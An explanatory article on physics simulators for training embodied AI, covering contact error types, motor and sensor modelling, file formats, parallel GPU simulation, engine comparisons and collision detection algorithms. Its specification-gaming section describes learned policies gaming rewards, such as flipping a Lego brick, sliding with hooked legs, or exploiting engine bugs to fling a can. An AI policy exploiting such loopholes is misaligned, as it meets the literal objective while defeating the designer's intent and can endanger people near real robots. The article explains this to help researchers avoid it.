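# Contact, friction and specification errors in physics simulators for embodied AI

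## What a physics simulator does and four ways it can be wrong

A physics simulator is software that computes how bodies move, touch and slide. Researchers use it to train and test embodied agents, which are programs that perceive and act through a body, such as a robot or a figure that exists only in software. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) splits this software into two levels. The lower level is the physics engine, which computes the motion and contact of the simulated bodies. Common engines include MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet. The upper level adds scenes, cameras and other sensors, robot models and tasks. An environment consists of an engine, a scene, a body, its sensors, a task, and rules for starting and ending a trial.

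A simple task shows most of what a physics simulator does. A robot arm with a gripper has to pick up a drinks can and put it in a basket. The task comes from RoboTwin, a PhysX-based collection of simulated tasks for testing robots.

### Training by trial and error

An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent perceives into actions. For the can task, the policy might take camera images and the arm's joint angles as input and output a target position for each joint and for the gripper. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it.

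In reinforcement learning the adjustment works by trial and error. At first the arm flails. The environment returns a number at each moment, the reward, which might be higher when the can is in the air and higher still when it lies in the basket. The training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, runs more trials, and adjusts again. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the usual formal statement, in which training looks for the policy π with the largest expected return:

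J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over many trials. The formula contains no can and no basket. Whatever the designer wants has to reach the policy through the rewards and through the motions that the engine computes. (Other policies learn by copying recorded demonstrations. For those the simulator is often a source of demonstrations or a place to test.)

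Robots are trained in simulation mainly because learning by trial and error takes so many trials. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would require months of continuous running on a physical robot. The robot would wear out, and someone would have to stand by to pick it up when it fell. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reports that some policies require billions of calls to the simulator. A simulated fall does no damage, and the engine holds the can's exact position at every moment, so a reward can use it without any sensor.

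Graphics processors have shortened training further because they can run thousands of copies of an environment in parallel. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), the simulator Isaac Gym cut training times from days to hours this way. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reduced the training time for humanoid walking to 15 minutes, and *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) reduced the time for humanoid walking and the tracking of recorded motions to under a minute.

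### One physics step

The engine advances simulated time in small jumps, called physics steps, of a few milliseconds each. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, divide the work into three routines: the dynamics of the bodies without contact, the detection of collisions, and the dynamics of contact. With the action at the front and the observations at the back, a step of the can task goes roughly like this:

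1. The engine reads the current action, for instance "keep the gripper closed and raise the arm", and converts it into forces at the joints.
2. It computes the free motion, meaning the velocity each body would have at the end of the step if nothing touched anything. RoboTwin's step lasts 4 milliseconds, in which gravity gives a loose can about 0.04 metres per second of downward speed.
3. It looks for contacts. For each pair of nearby shapes it computes the gap between them or, if they intersect, the overlap: the depth to which the two solids occupy the same space. It also finds the points and the direction in which they push on each other.
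4. The solver, the algorithm that computes the contact forces, finds forces that keep the bodies from passing into one another and that resist sliding.
5. The engine adds the effect of those forces to the free velocities, then moves every body by its new velocity times the length of the step.
6. The environment returns new observations and a reward.

Real engines use a somewhat different order. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation lists 25 stages, and the search for contacts comes well before the motor forces. The solver still runs late because it needs both the contacts and the free motion. The first and last items in the list above also happen less often than the rest. In LIBERO, another collection of robot tasks, one policy action covers 25 physics steps of 2 milliseconds, so the policy gets a new view of the scene about twenty times a second and never observes what happens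 in between.

Most of the difficulty sits in the fourth item. In the notation of Beker and colleagues, slightly simplified, the velocity at the points of contact after the step is

v⁺ = v_free + G f Δt

where f stands for the contact forces, Δt for the length of the step, and G for a matrix that gives the change in velocity per unit of push (large for light bodies, small for heavy ones). Take the can at rest on the floor of the basket, and treat the floor as fixed. Its free velocity is 0.04 metres per second downward, the floor permits no downward motion, and G is simply one divided by the can's mass. The force that brings v⁺ to zero is then the can's own weight, about a tenth of a newton for a can of 10 grams.

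That case can be solved in one line. When two fingers, a wall and a floor all touch the can, each force changes the velocities at the other contacts, so the solver has to find all the forces together, while each contact may stick, slide or separate. By comparison, the free motion is well understood and takes little computation. Le Lidec and colleagues report that it takes a few microseconds for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom.

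### Four kinds of error

A simulator has a *bug* when its code does not correctly compute its own equations. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a robot arm put a can in a basket and let go. Within a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, with no part of the robot touching it, and the can flew out. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection had made the engine report that the can was deep inside a basket wall, and the solver removed the supposed overlap at once. This counts as a bug, even though every engine has dozens of numerical tolerances, because the distance between two given shapes has a correct value, and the can was actually about two centimetres clear of the wall. A later release of PhysX with a smaller threshold reports no contact there.

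With an *approximation*, the code correctly implements its equations, but the equations simplify the physics. Some simplification is unavoidable because contact forces come from atoms and microscopic roughness, which no one can simulate at the scale of a robot. Contact models therefore reproduce the effects of contact without the underlying mechanisms, as Beker and colleagues point out. The simulated can and basket are perfectly rigid, whereas a real can dents and a real basket gives a little. Engines also differ in how they treat an overlap. PhysX pushes the two bodies apart within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. MuJoCo uses soft contact, which allows a small overlap and removes it gradually, like a damped spring. The same can in the same overlap will therefore move differently in the two engines, and this difference is not a bug. The MuJoCo documentation describes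 hard and soft models as different approximations to physical reality, each with its own strengths.

Finite time steps and solvers that stop before reaching the exact answer also belong here, because in both cases the developers knowingly gave up accuracy for speed. The loss can still be large. Le Lidec and colleagues compared the common contact models and found that some can severely widen the difference between simulation and reality.

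A *description error* is a mistake in what the user gives the engine, such as a wrong mass, shape, friction value or starting position. RoboTwin's can weighs 10 grams, which is a little light even for an empty drinks can, and a full one weighs more than thirty times as much. A policy trained on the light can might learn a grip that lets a full one slip. In LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues found that about a third of the stored starting states put objects partly inside the floor or the table, so the engine pushes them out before the robot has moved. The policy they tested succeeded about as often from those states as from the others, so a description error can be large without visibly affecting the success rate.

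A *task error* occurs when the reward or the success check does not match what the designer wants, which can happen even when the physics is perfect. RoboTwin checks whether the can has ended up in the basket, and an ejected can sometimes falls back in and passes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face and flipped the brick over instead. A reward for the height of the can's bottom, intended to encourage lifting, would have the same flaw, because a policy could collect some of the reward by turning the can upside down.

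Engineers who simulate the flow of air and water have sorted errors in a similar way for decades. *A Summary of Industrial Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Yeo, 2020) lists errors of physical modelling, errors from dividing space and time into finite steps, errors from iteration and rounding, and mistakes by programmers or users. The first three are mostly approximations. The last combines bugs and wrong inputs, which is awkward for robotics because the people who write the engine are rarely the ones who enter an object's mass. The list doesn't include task errors, since a flow simulation has no reward.

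Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a program's output with known solutions of its equations, from validation, which compares it with experiments. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) describes verification as mainly a matter of mathematics and validation as mainly a matter of physics. Verification can expose a bug, while validation can expose an approximation that is too crude or a description that is wrong. A simulator could pass both checks and still have a badly written reward.

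Oberkampf and Trucano also warn that nobody can prove a complex program free of errors, and that several errors may cancel each other out and make a model look valid. Suppose the simulated gripper squeezes too weakly, but the friction value for the can is too high, so the can stays in the grip as it does in the laboratory. Correcting only one of the two values will make the simulation look worse.

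### The sim-to-real gap

For a robot, these errors matter when the policy leaves the simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a policy does in simulation and what it does on a real robot. Wong and colleagues write it as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

where ψ is any score for which higher is better. A policy that puts the can in the basket in 90 of 100 simulated trials and 60 of 100 real ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

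Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity, taken as an absolute difference, the performance gap. They distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real worlds. One gap can be large while the other is small. If the simulator gets fast impacts badly wrong but slow contacts about right, a policy that lowers the can gently will transfer well and one that tosses it will not. They argue that an exact copy of reality is unachievable, and that it is unnecessary if the policy tolerates the differences.

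A small gap between simulated and real scores is weak evidence on its own, because an arm that never moves scores zero in both and has no gap. The gap can also be negative. If the engine ejects a can that a real basket would have held, the simulated score is too low.

The reality gap can be measured without a policy. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, ran 16 trials in which they rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes and recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds. They then built the same scene in seven simulators, using sizes, masses and friction values measured in a laboratory, and paired simulated cubes with real ones to minimise the average distance between them. That distance was 2.5 centimetres in the closest simulator, ManiSkill, and 4.0 in the next, MJX. Part of that distance is not simulator error, because a second batch of real trials would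 also have differed from the first. Still, a few centimetres can determine whether a can lands inside a basket or on its rim.

### The simulator as a specification

Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. The environment matters because the return is computed from rewards, which depend on where the can goes, and the engine alone determines that. Newton's laws affect a policy's training only through the engine's output, which includes the engine's errors. If pressing the can against the rim at a certain angle made the engine fling it into the basket, training would reinforce that behaviour like any other successful solution.

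In one example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had assumed, probably without putting it into words, that the simulated ground would not allow this. Such behaviour is an exploit, meaning that it scores well only because of an error in the simulator or the task.

Most simulator errors never become exploits. The flying can was not an exploit, because RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which follow a fixed plan and learn nothing, lose the can in the same way. An error becomes an exploit only if a policy encounters it during training and the result increases its reward. Over billions of physics steps, even rare events can occur. Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole where a weaker one would have settled for something close to the intended behaviour.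 A simulator that was good enough for one algorithm may therefore not be good enough for a stronger one.

How much an exploit matters depends on what the simulator is for. As Krakovna and colleagues grant, it may count as a success for someone who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward, but not for someone who wants the can in the basket. The flinging trick would fail with a real basket, which has no bugs to exploit, but it would fail on a moving machine. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy built on a simulator's inaccuracies can endanger the robot and the people near it. An avatar, a simulated body in a virtual world, is never tested in reality.

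## Building the environment: bodies, motors, scenes and parallel copies

A physics engine needs a numerical description of the robot and its surroundings before it can simulate them. Even a single arm with a gripper takes a few hundred numbers. Most come from the manufacturer's design files, some from data sheets, and some are guesses. The engine treats them all alike, so a wrong mass goes into the equations uncorrected.

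### The body and the scene

A robot description consists of rigid links and the joints that connect them. Each joint has a position, an axis and a type, such as a hinge, which turns, or a slider, which moves along a line. Each link has a mass, a centre of mass and an inertia, which is its resistance to angular acceleration and depends on how far the mass lies from the axis. A 1-kilogram gripper whose mass sits 10 centimetres from the wrist axis has an inertia of about 1 × 0.1² = 0.01 kg·m², so a torque of 1 newton-metre accelerates it at about 100 radians per second squared.

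Inertia depends on the square of distance, so mistakes in units cause large errors. An inertia of 0.01 kg·m² is 100 in kg·cm², and an engine that reads the 100 as kg·m² simulates a gripper 10,000 times too hard to turn. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for version 6.2 of Isaac Sim, the company's robot simulator, list a fix for this sort of mistake. The program that exports robot descriptions now converts lengths, inertias and motor values consistently when the scene uses centimetres or millimetres.

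A link usually has two shapes, a detailed one for the cameras and a simpler one for contact. The builder also sets joint limits, friction values, sensors, starting states and the conditions that end a trial. Each of these has a typical error:

| What the builder specifies | Typical error | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Joint axis | Wrong direction | The elbow bends backwards |
| Mass and inertia | A placeholder value nobody replaced | The arm swings faster or slower than the real one at the same torque |
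| Visual and collision shapes | The two do not coincide | The gripper pushes the can without appearing to touch it |
| Joint limits | Missing or too wide | The policy folds the arm into a pose the real joint cannot reach |
| Friction | Too high | A light pinch holds the simulated can, and the real one slips |
| Sensors | No noise, offset or delay | The policy relies on precision the real sensor lacks |
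| Starting states | Objects overlap the table | Objects jump in the first physics step |
| End of trial | The trial stops once the can crosses the rim | A throw that would have bounced out counts as a success |

Some errors are hard to avoid because the engine has no parameter for the correct value. For their ball-and-cubes experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.65 for a body at rest on the rough wooden floor and 0.45 for a sliding one. MuJoCo accepts only one sliding friction coefficient and uses it for both cases. With 0.65, a moving cube stops too early, and with 0.45, a resting cube starts to slide too easily.

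Simulated sensors can be made more realistic by adding errors to their readings. In *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez and colleagues, 2026), a software package for training humanoids, the policies meant for real robots receive joint angles with an offset of up to 0.02 radians that stays constant during each trial, plus fresh noise at every reading. On a leg 80 centimetres long, that offset alone shifts the foot's apparent position by up to 1.6 centimetres. The policies don't receive the robot's position in the room, because the robot has no sensor for it.

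### File formats and what they lose

Most robot descriptions use one of three file formats. URDF lists links and joints as a tree, so it cannot represent closed loops such as the linkages in some robot legs. MJCF, MuJoCo's format, can close a loop with an extra constraint and also holds contact and solver settings. OpenUSD, which Pixar published in 2016 for 3D scenes, keeps the robot, room, cameras and physics in one hierarchy. *Isaac Lab* argues that URDF and MJCF are too limited for rich scenes, and that OpenUSD lets different tools share such scenes. However, the physics description that tools share covers only basics such as bodies, joints and materials. Settings specific to PhysX or MuJoCo go into separate extensions, so two engines can load the same file and still simulate it differently.

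Conversion loses more. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* documents what changes when Newton, a newer engine that can use MuJoCo as one of its solvers, translates a model for it:

- MuJoCo's collision detection needs convex shapes, so any other mesh becomes its convex hull, the shape that a tightly stretched wrapper would have. The basket turns into a solid block and the can comes to rest on top. (Users can avoid this by switching to Newton's own collision detection.)
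- Joint speed limits disappear, because MuJoCo has no equivalent. A policy can then learn to whip the arm around faster than the real joint turns.
- Builders often switch off contact between parts that overlap by design, such as neighbouring links. The translation has room for 32 groups of such exclusions. Shapes in any further group collide with everything, without a warning, and the overlapping links push each other apart at every step.

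According to Humanoid Guide's *Newton v1.5.0 adds vectorized joint control for robot simulation*, Newton 1.5 preserves masses, collision exclusions and loop-closing constraints more faithfully during import than earlier versions did. Robot models imported with earlier versions may still lack details that were lost in the process.

Engines store orientation as a quaternion, four numbers of which one, w, gives the amount of rotation, but the order of the numbers varies. MuJoCo puts w first and Newton puts it last. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot training, switched from first to last with its 3.0 beta. The numbers (1, 0, 0, 0) mean no rotation in the old order and a half-turn in the new one, so old code that places a robot upright would place it upside down in the new version. NVIDIA's *R²D²*, an article that introduces Isaac Lab, includes a sample head camera with the orientation (0.9945,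 0, 0.1045, 0). With w first, that is a tilt of 12 degrees. In version 3.0, the same line would rotate the camera by 180 degrees.

The meaning of a setting can also change between versions of an engine. MuJoCo 3.9 (May 2026) redefined two contact settings, margin and gap. A shape with both set to 0.1 used to push back only when it touched something. It now pushes from 10 centimetres away, so MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) tells users to change the margin in such files to zero.

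### The motor model

Policies seldom command torques directly. The usual action is a target angle for each joint, and a simple law converts it:

torque = kp (target − angle) − kd (angular velocity)

The kp term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the kd term brakes it. Many real motor drives use the same control law, including those in the humanoid that Al-Hafez and colleagues tested their policies on.

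The wrist from above has an inertia of 0.01 kg·m², with kp = 100, kd = 2 and a physics step of 5 milliseconds. If the engine computes the torque from the angle and speed at the start of each step, then without gravity the remaining error shrinks by a quarter per step, and 0.3% of it is left after a tenth of a second. Gravity exerts a torque of about 1 newton-metre on a horizontal gripper, so the wrist sags by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. With kp = 10 it would sag by almost six degrees, which is why builders like high gains.

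With kd raised to 5, the brake changes the speed over one step by 5 × 0.005 / 0.01 = 2.5 times its own value, so the wrist ends the step turning the other way, and faster. Each following step overcorrects again. With both terms of the law included, the motion grows by about two thirds per step, and a tremor of 0.01 radians per second passes 200 radians per second within a tenth of a second. A torque limit of 10 newton-metres stops the growth but not the tremor. The wrist then rattles at 2.5 radians per second, reversing at every step, over an arc of less than one degree. This motion is almost invisible on video, but it shakes any object in the gripper 100 times a second.

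A real wrist with kd = 5 would move sluggishly but stay stable. The simulated wrist becomes unstable because the time step is too long for that much damping. An engine can avoid this by computing the damping torque from the speed at the end of the step instead of the beginning.

Delay has a similar effect. If the measured angle and speed reach the control law one step late, even the well-behaved gains (100 and 2) produce an oscillation of about 30 hertz that grows by 14% per step. Real robots always have some delay. On the AgiBot X2 Ultra humanoid, Al-Hafez and colleagues report that the policy takes 2 milliseconds to compute and uses measurements that are about 2 milliseconds old. Before trying a policy on the robot, they run the controller and a simulated robot as two separate programs, so that the policy is tested with delay. A policy trained without delay can learn quick corrections that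 arrive late on the hardware and make the robot shake.

Torque limits matter most when a joint is far from its target. When the wrist is one radian from its target, the commanded torque is 100 newton-metres. Without a limit, the wrist reaches 50 radians per second after a single step, compared with 5 under a limit of 10 newton-metres. A missing limit is easy to overlook because the Isaac Sim 6.2 exporter writes a limit of one million into the URDF file when a motorised joint has none. A policy trained on that file could learn to flick the can into the basket by snapping the wrist faster than any motor of that size could.

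Grippers have the same problem. To hold a can 6 centimetres wide, a policy typically commands the fingers to close completely, which puts each finger's target 3 centimetres inside the can. With a gain of 10,000 newtons per metre, this produces a commanded force of 300 newtons per finger, which the solver has to balance against the rule that solids do not overlap. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 5.1 describe a new option that solves the robot's contacts last so that grippers sink into objects less, especially when the joints are badly tuned.

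The torque can also depend on whether the limit applies to the sum of the two terms or to each term separately. In mjlab, a training framework built on MuJoCo Warp, the engine's version for graphics processors, the limit caps the sum, according to GitPedia's *mujocolab/mjlab* (2026). If the spring term is +15, the brake −12 and the limit 10, capping the sum leaves a torque of 3, whereas capping each term separately gives +10 and −10, which cancel out.

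A list of links easily omits the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor, which also resists acceleration. At a geared joint, this inertia is multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor of 0.00001 kg·m² behind a 50:1 gear contributes 0.025 kg·m², two and a half times the inertia of the gripper itself. Leaving it out makes the simulated wrist accelerate 3.5 times too fast and narrows the range of stable gains. With the rotor included, kd = 5 is stable at a 5-millisecond step. MuJoCo 3.7 added automatic scaling of rotor inertia and an electric motor model with heating, friction and uneven magnetic pull. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Isaac Sim 5.0 report better joint friction for PhysX and torque limits that depend on speed, since electric motors deliver less torque when they turn fast.

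As in LIBERO, one policy action usually covers several physics steps. In the tests by Al-Hafez and colleagues, the policy acts at 50 hertz (the control rate) and the physics runs at 200 hertz, so each action covers four steps of 5 milliseconds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, describes a simulated hand in Isaac Gym, the predecessor of Isaac Lab, with physics at 120 hertz and control at 60 or 20 hertz.

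The engine should recompute motor torque at every physics step. If it computed the wrist's torque only once per policy action and held it for 20 milliseconds, any motion would grow almost fivefold at every update with the gains of 100 and 2. Even the normal physics rate can be too slow for stiff motors, and Isaac Sim 6.2 has a setting that adds extra MuJoCo steps for them when it estimates a robot's parameters.

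### Thousands of copies at once

For parallel training, the builder makes one prototype environment and the software duplicates it. *Isaac Lab* describes a framework that stores the joint angles of all copies in one array, with a row for each robot. The physics, observations and rewards all use such arrays in the graphics card's memory, which avoids slow transfers to and from the main processor. The copies can have different masses or friction values, but Newton's MuJoCo solver requires them to have the same bodies, joints and shapes.

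A graphics processor is slow at simulating one robot and fast at simulating thousands. Al-Hafez and colleagues measured this with the Unitree G1 humanoid on an Nvidia RTX 4090 card and an Intel i9-13900KF processor. For a single copy, ordinary MuJoCo on the processor managed 1,126 environment steps per second and MuJoCo Warp only 402. With 4,096 copies MuJoCo Warp reached 338,543, which is almost two hours of robot time per second. Eight copies on the processor, each in its own process, reached 8,296. (The chip has 24 cores, so this was not its maximum.)

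Part of this speed comes from computing less exactly. *Kamino* (2026) notes that Newton's graphics-card solvers use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, whereas MuJoCo on an ordinary processor uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen. According to the MuJoCo documentation, collision detection, the solver and small friction values can be sensitive to this difference in precision. MuJoCo Warp also finds at most four contact points between two boxes by default. A specialised routine finds up to eight, and the documentation recommends trying it for stacking.

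Memory is also limited, so the builder has to set the maximum number of contacts and constraints for each copy in advance. Lower maximums make the simulation faster. MuJoCo Playground, a collection of training tasks, allows 8 contacts and 90 constraints for its G1 robot. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that the robot reaches both limits just by standing, and they raised them to 16 and 128. According to the MuJoCo documentation, exceeding a limit causes undefined behaviour. A hand could plausibly sink into the floor, for example, because its contact never reaches the solver. The engine prints a warning, but printing slows the simulation, and users can turn the warning off.

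Builders also choose model settings that make the simulation faster. Playground's G1 model limits the solver to three iterations per step, while MuJoCo's default limit is 100. Many humanoid models allow contact only between the feet and the floor, so one shin can pass through the other and a policy can learn a gait that would trip a real robot. Removing the other contacts made MJX, MuJoCo's older version for graphics processors, five to nine times faster, because MJX checks every possible pair of shapes at every step. The same change altered MuJoCo Warp's speed by less than 5%.

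Parallel runs are also harder to repeat. A graphics processor can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and collisions magnify the difference. Zhang and colleagues started 16 identical copies of their cube scene in each simulator. In Isaac Lab, the cubes' final positions differed by an average of 4.2 centimetres between copies, although repeating the whole run gave the same overall result. In MuJoCo Warp, both the copies and the repeated runs differed. Genesis and MJX showed no differences of either kind. If a builder changes one friction value in MuJoCo Warp and the cubes land 2 centimetres away, the builder can't tell whether the change caused it, because repeated runs without any change differed by about that much.

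### How fast, and compared with what

Zhang and colleagues also timed the simulators on one RTX 5070 card, counting physics steps only. One scene had a robot arm making random movements and the other had 27 falling cubes. They ran each simulator with as many copies as it could support:

| Simulator | Arm, steps per second | Cubes, steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11.1 million | 22,000 |
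| MuJoCo Warp | 3.5 million | 166,000 |
| MJX | 1.9 million | 5,300 |
| Isaac Lab (PhysX) | 1.9 million | 472,000 |
| ManiSkill (PhysX) | 0.15 million | 74,000 |

Genesis is the fastest of the five with the arm and the second slowest with the cubes, so an engine's speed can't be summed up in a single number. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill use the same engine, yet their speeds with the arm differ twelvefold. Madrona, a specialised simulator, was slightly faster than Isaac Lab with the cubes and ran 262,144 copies at once. But in the comparison with real cubes, its friction was so weak that the simulated cubes slid about two metres too far.

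Vendors' figures need more care. NVIDIA reports that MuJoCo Warp is 252 times faster than MJX for locomotion and 475 times faster for manipulation on its RTX PRO 6000 card. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the G1 on an RTX 4090 and found MuJoCo Warp 17 to 50 times faster when all parts of the robot could collide, but only 1.8 to 2.6 times faster for an older G1 model with settings tuned for MJX. Their card and tasks differ from NVIDIA's, so these results don't refute its figures, but they do show how much the speedup depends on how badly the scene suits MJX. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise*, an NVIDIA announcement, that Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton has up to 2.5 times the training throughput of Isaac Lab 2.3 with PhysX, but that comparison changes both the framework version and the engine.

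Abuelsamen shows that well-known simulator speeds often include different work. Isaac Gym's 150,000 steps per second for a robot hand on one A100 card includes observations and rewards. Isaac Lab's figure of over 900,000 also includes learning, but comes from eight cards. ManiSkill's 30,000 includes camera images but not rewards. Of the 47 papers in the survey that trained on graphics processors, 19 do not report how many parallel copies they ran.

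Total training time is more useful to someone who wants a trained robot. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained one policy on 40 recorded human motions in about 50 minutes on an RTX 6000 Ada card. They ran 4,096 copies of the environment for a total of 153 million steps, or about 35 days of simulated robot time.

### Engines in late 2026

**MuJoCo**, from Google DeepMind, stores a robot's pose as joint angles, so its links cannot drift apart at the joints. It computes soft contact forces by convex optimisation, which has no false optima where a solver could get stuck. MuJoCo Warp, developed jointly with NVIDIA, was officially released in February 2026 and runs the same contact model on NVIDIA graphics cards. According to the package's PyPI download page, *mujoco warp*, it lacks some options, including a correction that suppresses slow slipping.

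**PhysX** is NVIDIA's older engine and remains the default in Isaac Sim 6.2. Its default solver goes through the contacts repeatedly, correcting each in turn. PhysX also simulates cloth, soft bodies and liquids.

**Newton** is a shared framework for several physics solvers. NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded it as an open-source project under the Linux Foundation. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* describes the main solvers in version 1.0: MuJoCo Warp for ordinary robots; Disney's Kamino for mechanisms with closed loops; one solver for cables, cloth and rubber; and another for sand and similar ground.

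**Drake**, from the Toyota Research Institute, uses a convex approximation of contact related to MuJoCo's. It can also model a contact as an area with varying pressure, whereas most engines use a few points. Newton has adopted this idea, and the institute now works on Newton's contact models too.

**Genesis** covers the widest range of materials, with separate methods for rigid bodies, soft solids, grains and liquids. Claims that it runs very fast circulate online, but Abuelsamen found no figure in the project's own description to support them.

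**Isaac Lab 3.0**, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, is a framework without its own physics engine. Users define the task once and choose the engine with a setting. Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends* lists PhysX as the stable default and Newton as a beta. It also lists Newton as differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in the inputs would alter the motion. But MuJoCo Warp, the default solver when Newton is selected, is not differentiable, according to the MuJoCo documentation.

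"Trained in Isaac Lab" can thus refer to engines that make different contact errors. Abuelsamen writes that "naming a simulator no longer names its physics" and asks researchers to report the engine and solver along with the framework. Researchers should also report the physics step, which the paper that introduced Isaac Lab doesn't give for any of its tasks.

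## Collision detection: how the engine decides that two bodies touch

Before the solver can compute a contact force, the engine has to find out which bodies touch and where. For every pair of shapes that overlap or nearly do, collision detection returns three things, here in the notation of Beker and colleagues:

- a pair of nearest points, p₁ on the first body and p₂ on the second, where the contact force will act (in an overlap, these are the points that lie deepest inside the other body)
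- a contact normal n, an arrow of length one that points from the second body towards the first
- the signed distance d = n · (p₁ − p₂), which is positive across a gap and negative in an overlap

For a can 3 millimetres above the floor of the basket, the normal points straight up and the signed distance is +3 millimetres. If the can sinks 1 millimetre into the floor, the normal stays the same and the distance becomes −1 millimetre.

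The solver uses only these numbers. According to the *Collisions* chapter of the Newton engine's documentation, a mesh may have hundreds of thousands of triangles, but the solver never reads them.

### Ruling out distant pairs

A scene with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 435 pairs for 30 shapes and 44,850 for 300. That is far too many to test exactly in every physics step, so engines start with a fast filter called the broad phase. It puts a box around each shape and discards every pair whose boxes do not overlap.

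Even comparing every pair of boxes takes time in a large scene. A common shortcut, sweep-and-prune, sorts the boxes along one line and compares only those that overlap along it. MuJoCo picks the line along which the shapes are most spread out. It then drops pairs the user has excluded and pairs on the same body or, by default, on neighbouring links. The remaining pairs go to the narrow phase, which computes the actual distances.

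### Convex shapes: GJK and EPA

A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ball, a box and a can are convex, but a bowl is not. For some convex pairs, such as a ball and a flat floor, a simple formula determines whether they touch. For the others, most engines use the Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi algorithm (GJK) or a related algorithm.

GJK needs only one operation from each shape, the support function, which takes a direction and returns the shape's furthest point in that direction. For a square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2) and the direction (2, 1), the dot products 2x + y at the four corners are 0, 4, 6 and 2, so the support function returns (2, 2). Checking every corner takes longer for detailed shapes because the computation generally grows in proportion to the number of corners (*Memory Optimization for Convex Hull Support Point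 Queries*, 2025).

A triangular wedge with corners (5, 1), (7, 0) and (7, 3) sits to the right of the square. Subtracting every point of the wedge from every point of the square gives a convex shape called the difference shape. Its distance from the origin equals the distance between the two bodies. If the bodies overlap, the difference shape contains the origin, because a shared point minus itself is zero.

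Building the whole difference shape would be slow. GJK avoids this because the furthest point of the difference shape in a direction u is the square's furthest point in direction u minus the wedge's furthest point in direction −u. Starting from an arbitrary difference, (0, 0) − (7, 3) = (−7, −3), the algorithm searches towards the origin:

| Search direction | Corner of the square | Corner of the wedge | Difference |
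|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | (2, 2) | (5, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| (3, −1) | (2, 0) | (5, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) or (2, 2) | (5, 1) | nothing closer |

After the first search, (−3, 1) is the closest point to the origin on the line back to the start, so the algorithm drops the starting point. The second search adds (−3, −1). The line between these two differences comes closest to the origin at (−3, 0), and the third search finds nothing beyond it. The bodies are therefore 3 centimetres apart, with nearest points (2, 1) on the square and (5, 1) on the wedge. In three dimensions, the algorithm keeps up to four points instead of three, as *High Precision Real Time Collision Detection* (2020) describes.

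If the wedge moves 4 centimetres to the left, its tip lies inside the square at (1, 1). GJK then reports an overlap but not its depth. To find the depth, the Expanding Polytope Algorithm (EPA) starts with a triangle of differences that surrounds the origin. It finds the side closest to the origin and searches for a point of the difference shape beyond that side. If it finds one, it replaces the side with two that meet at that point, and repeats. It stops when no point of the shape lies beyond the closest side.

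Here the closest side is 1 centimetre to the right of the origin, so the overlap is 1 centimetre deep, and moving the wedge 1 centimetre to the right separates the bodies. The next shortest way out, at right angles to one of the wedge's slanted sides, is 1.34 centimetres long. EPA always returns the shortest way out, which may not be the way the body came in.

EPA is often slower than GJK, according to *A Ray Intersection Algorithm for Fast Growth Distance Computation Between Convex Sets* (2026). Newton uses another method, Minkowski Portal Refinement, to find the depth of an overlap, and Genesis' *Rigid Collision Detection* lists it as the default for convex pairs.

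In their standard form, all these algorithms return a single contact point per pair, but a box that rests on one point tips over. MuJoCo's older method finds more points by tilting the two shapes by a thousandth of a radian and repeating the test, which takes five times as much computation. A newer method finds them in one pass with little extra computation, and MuJoCo has returned several points by default since version 3.8 (April 2026).

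### Bowls, baskets and other hollow shapes

GJK and EPA cannot handle a hollow shape directly, so MuJoCo uses the basket's convex hull, a solid block, for collision detection. It still draws the original mesh, so the basket looks hollow on screen.

ROS's *Tips for Modeling Complex Geometries*, which draws on work at a NASA facility, describes a model of a lunar habitat. When the habitat was a single mesh, its convex hull kept the robot from reaching onto the porch. Exporting the module, porch and stairs as separate parts solved that problem, but the module's convex hull still covered its openings, so the robot could not reach inside.
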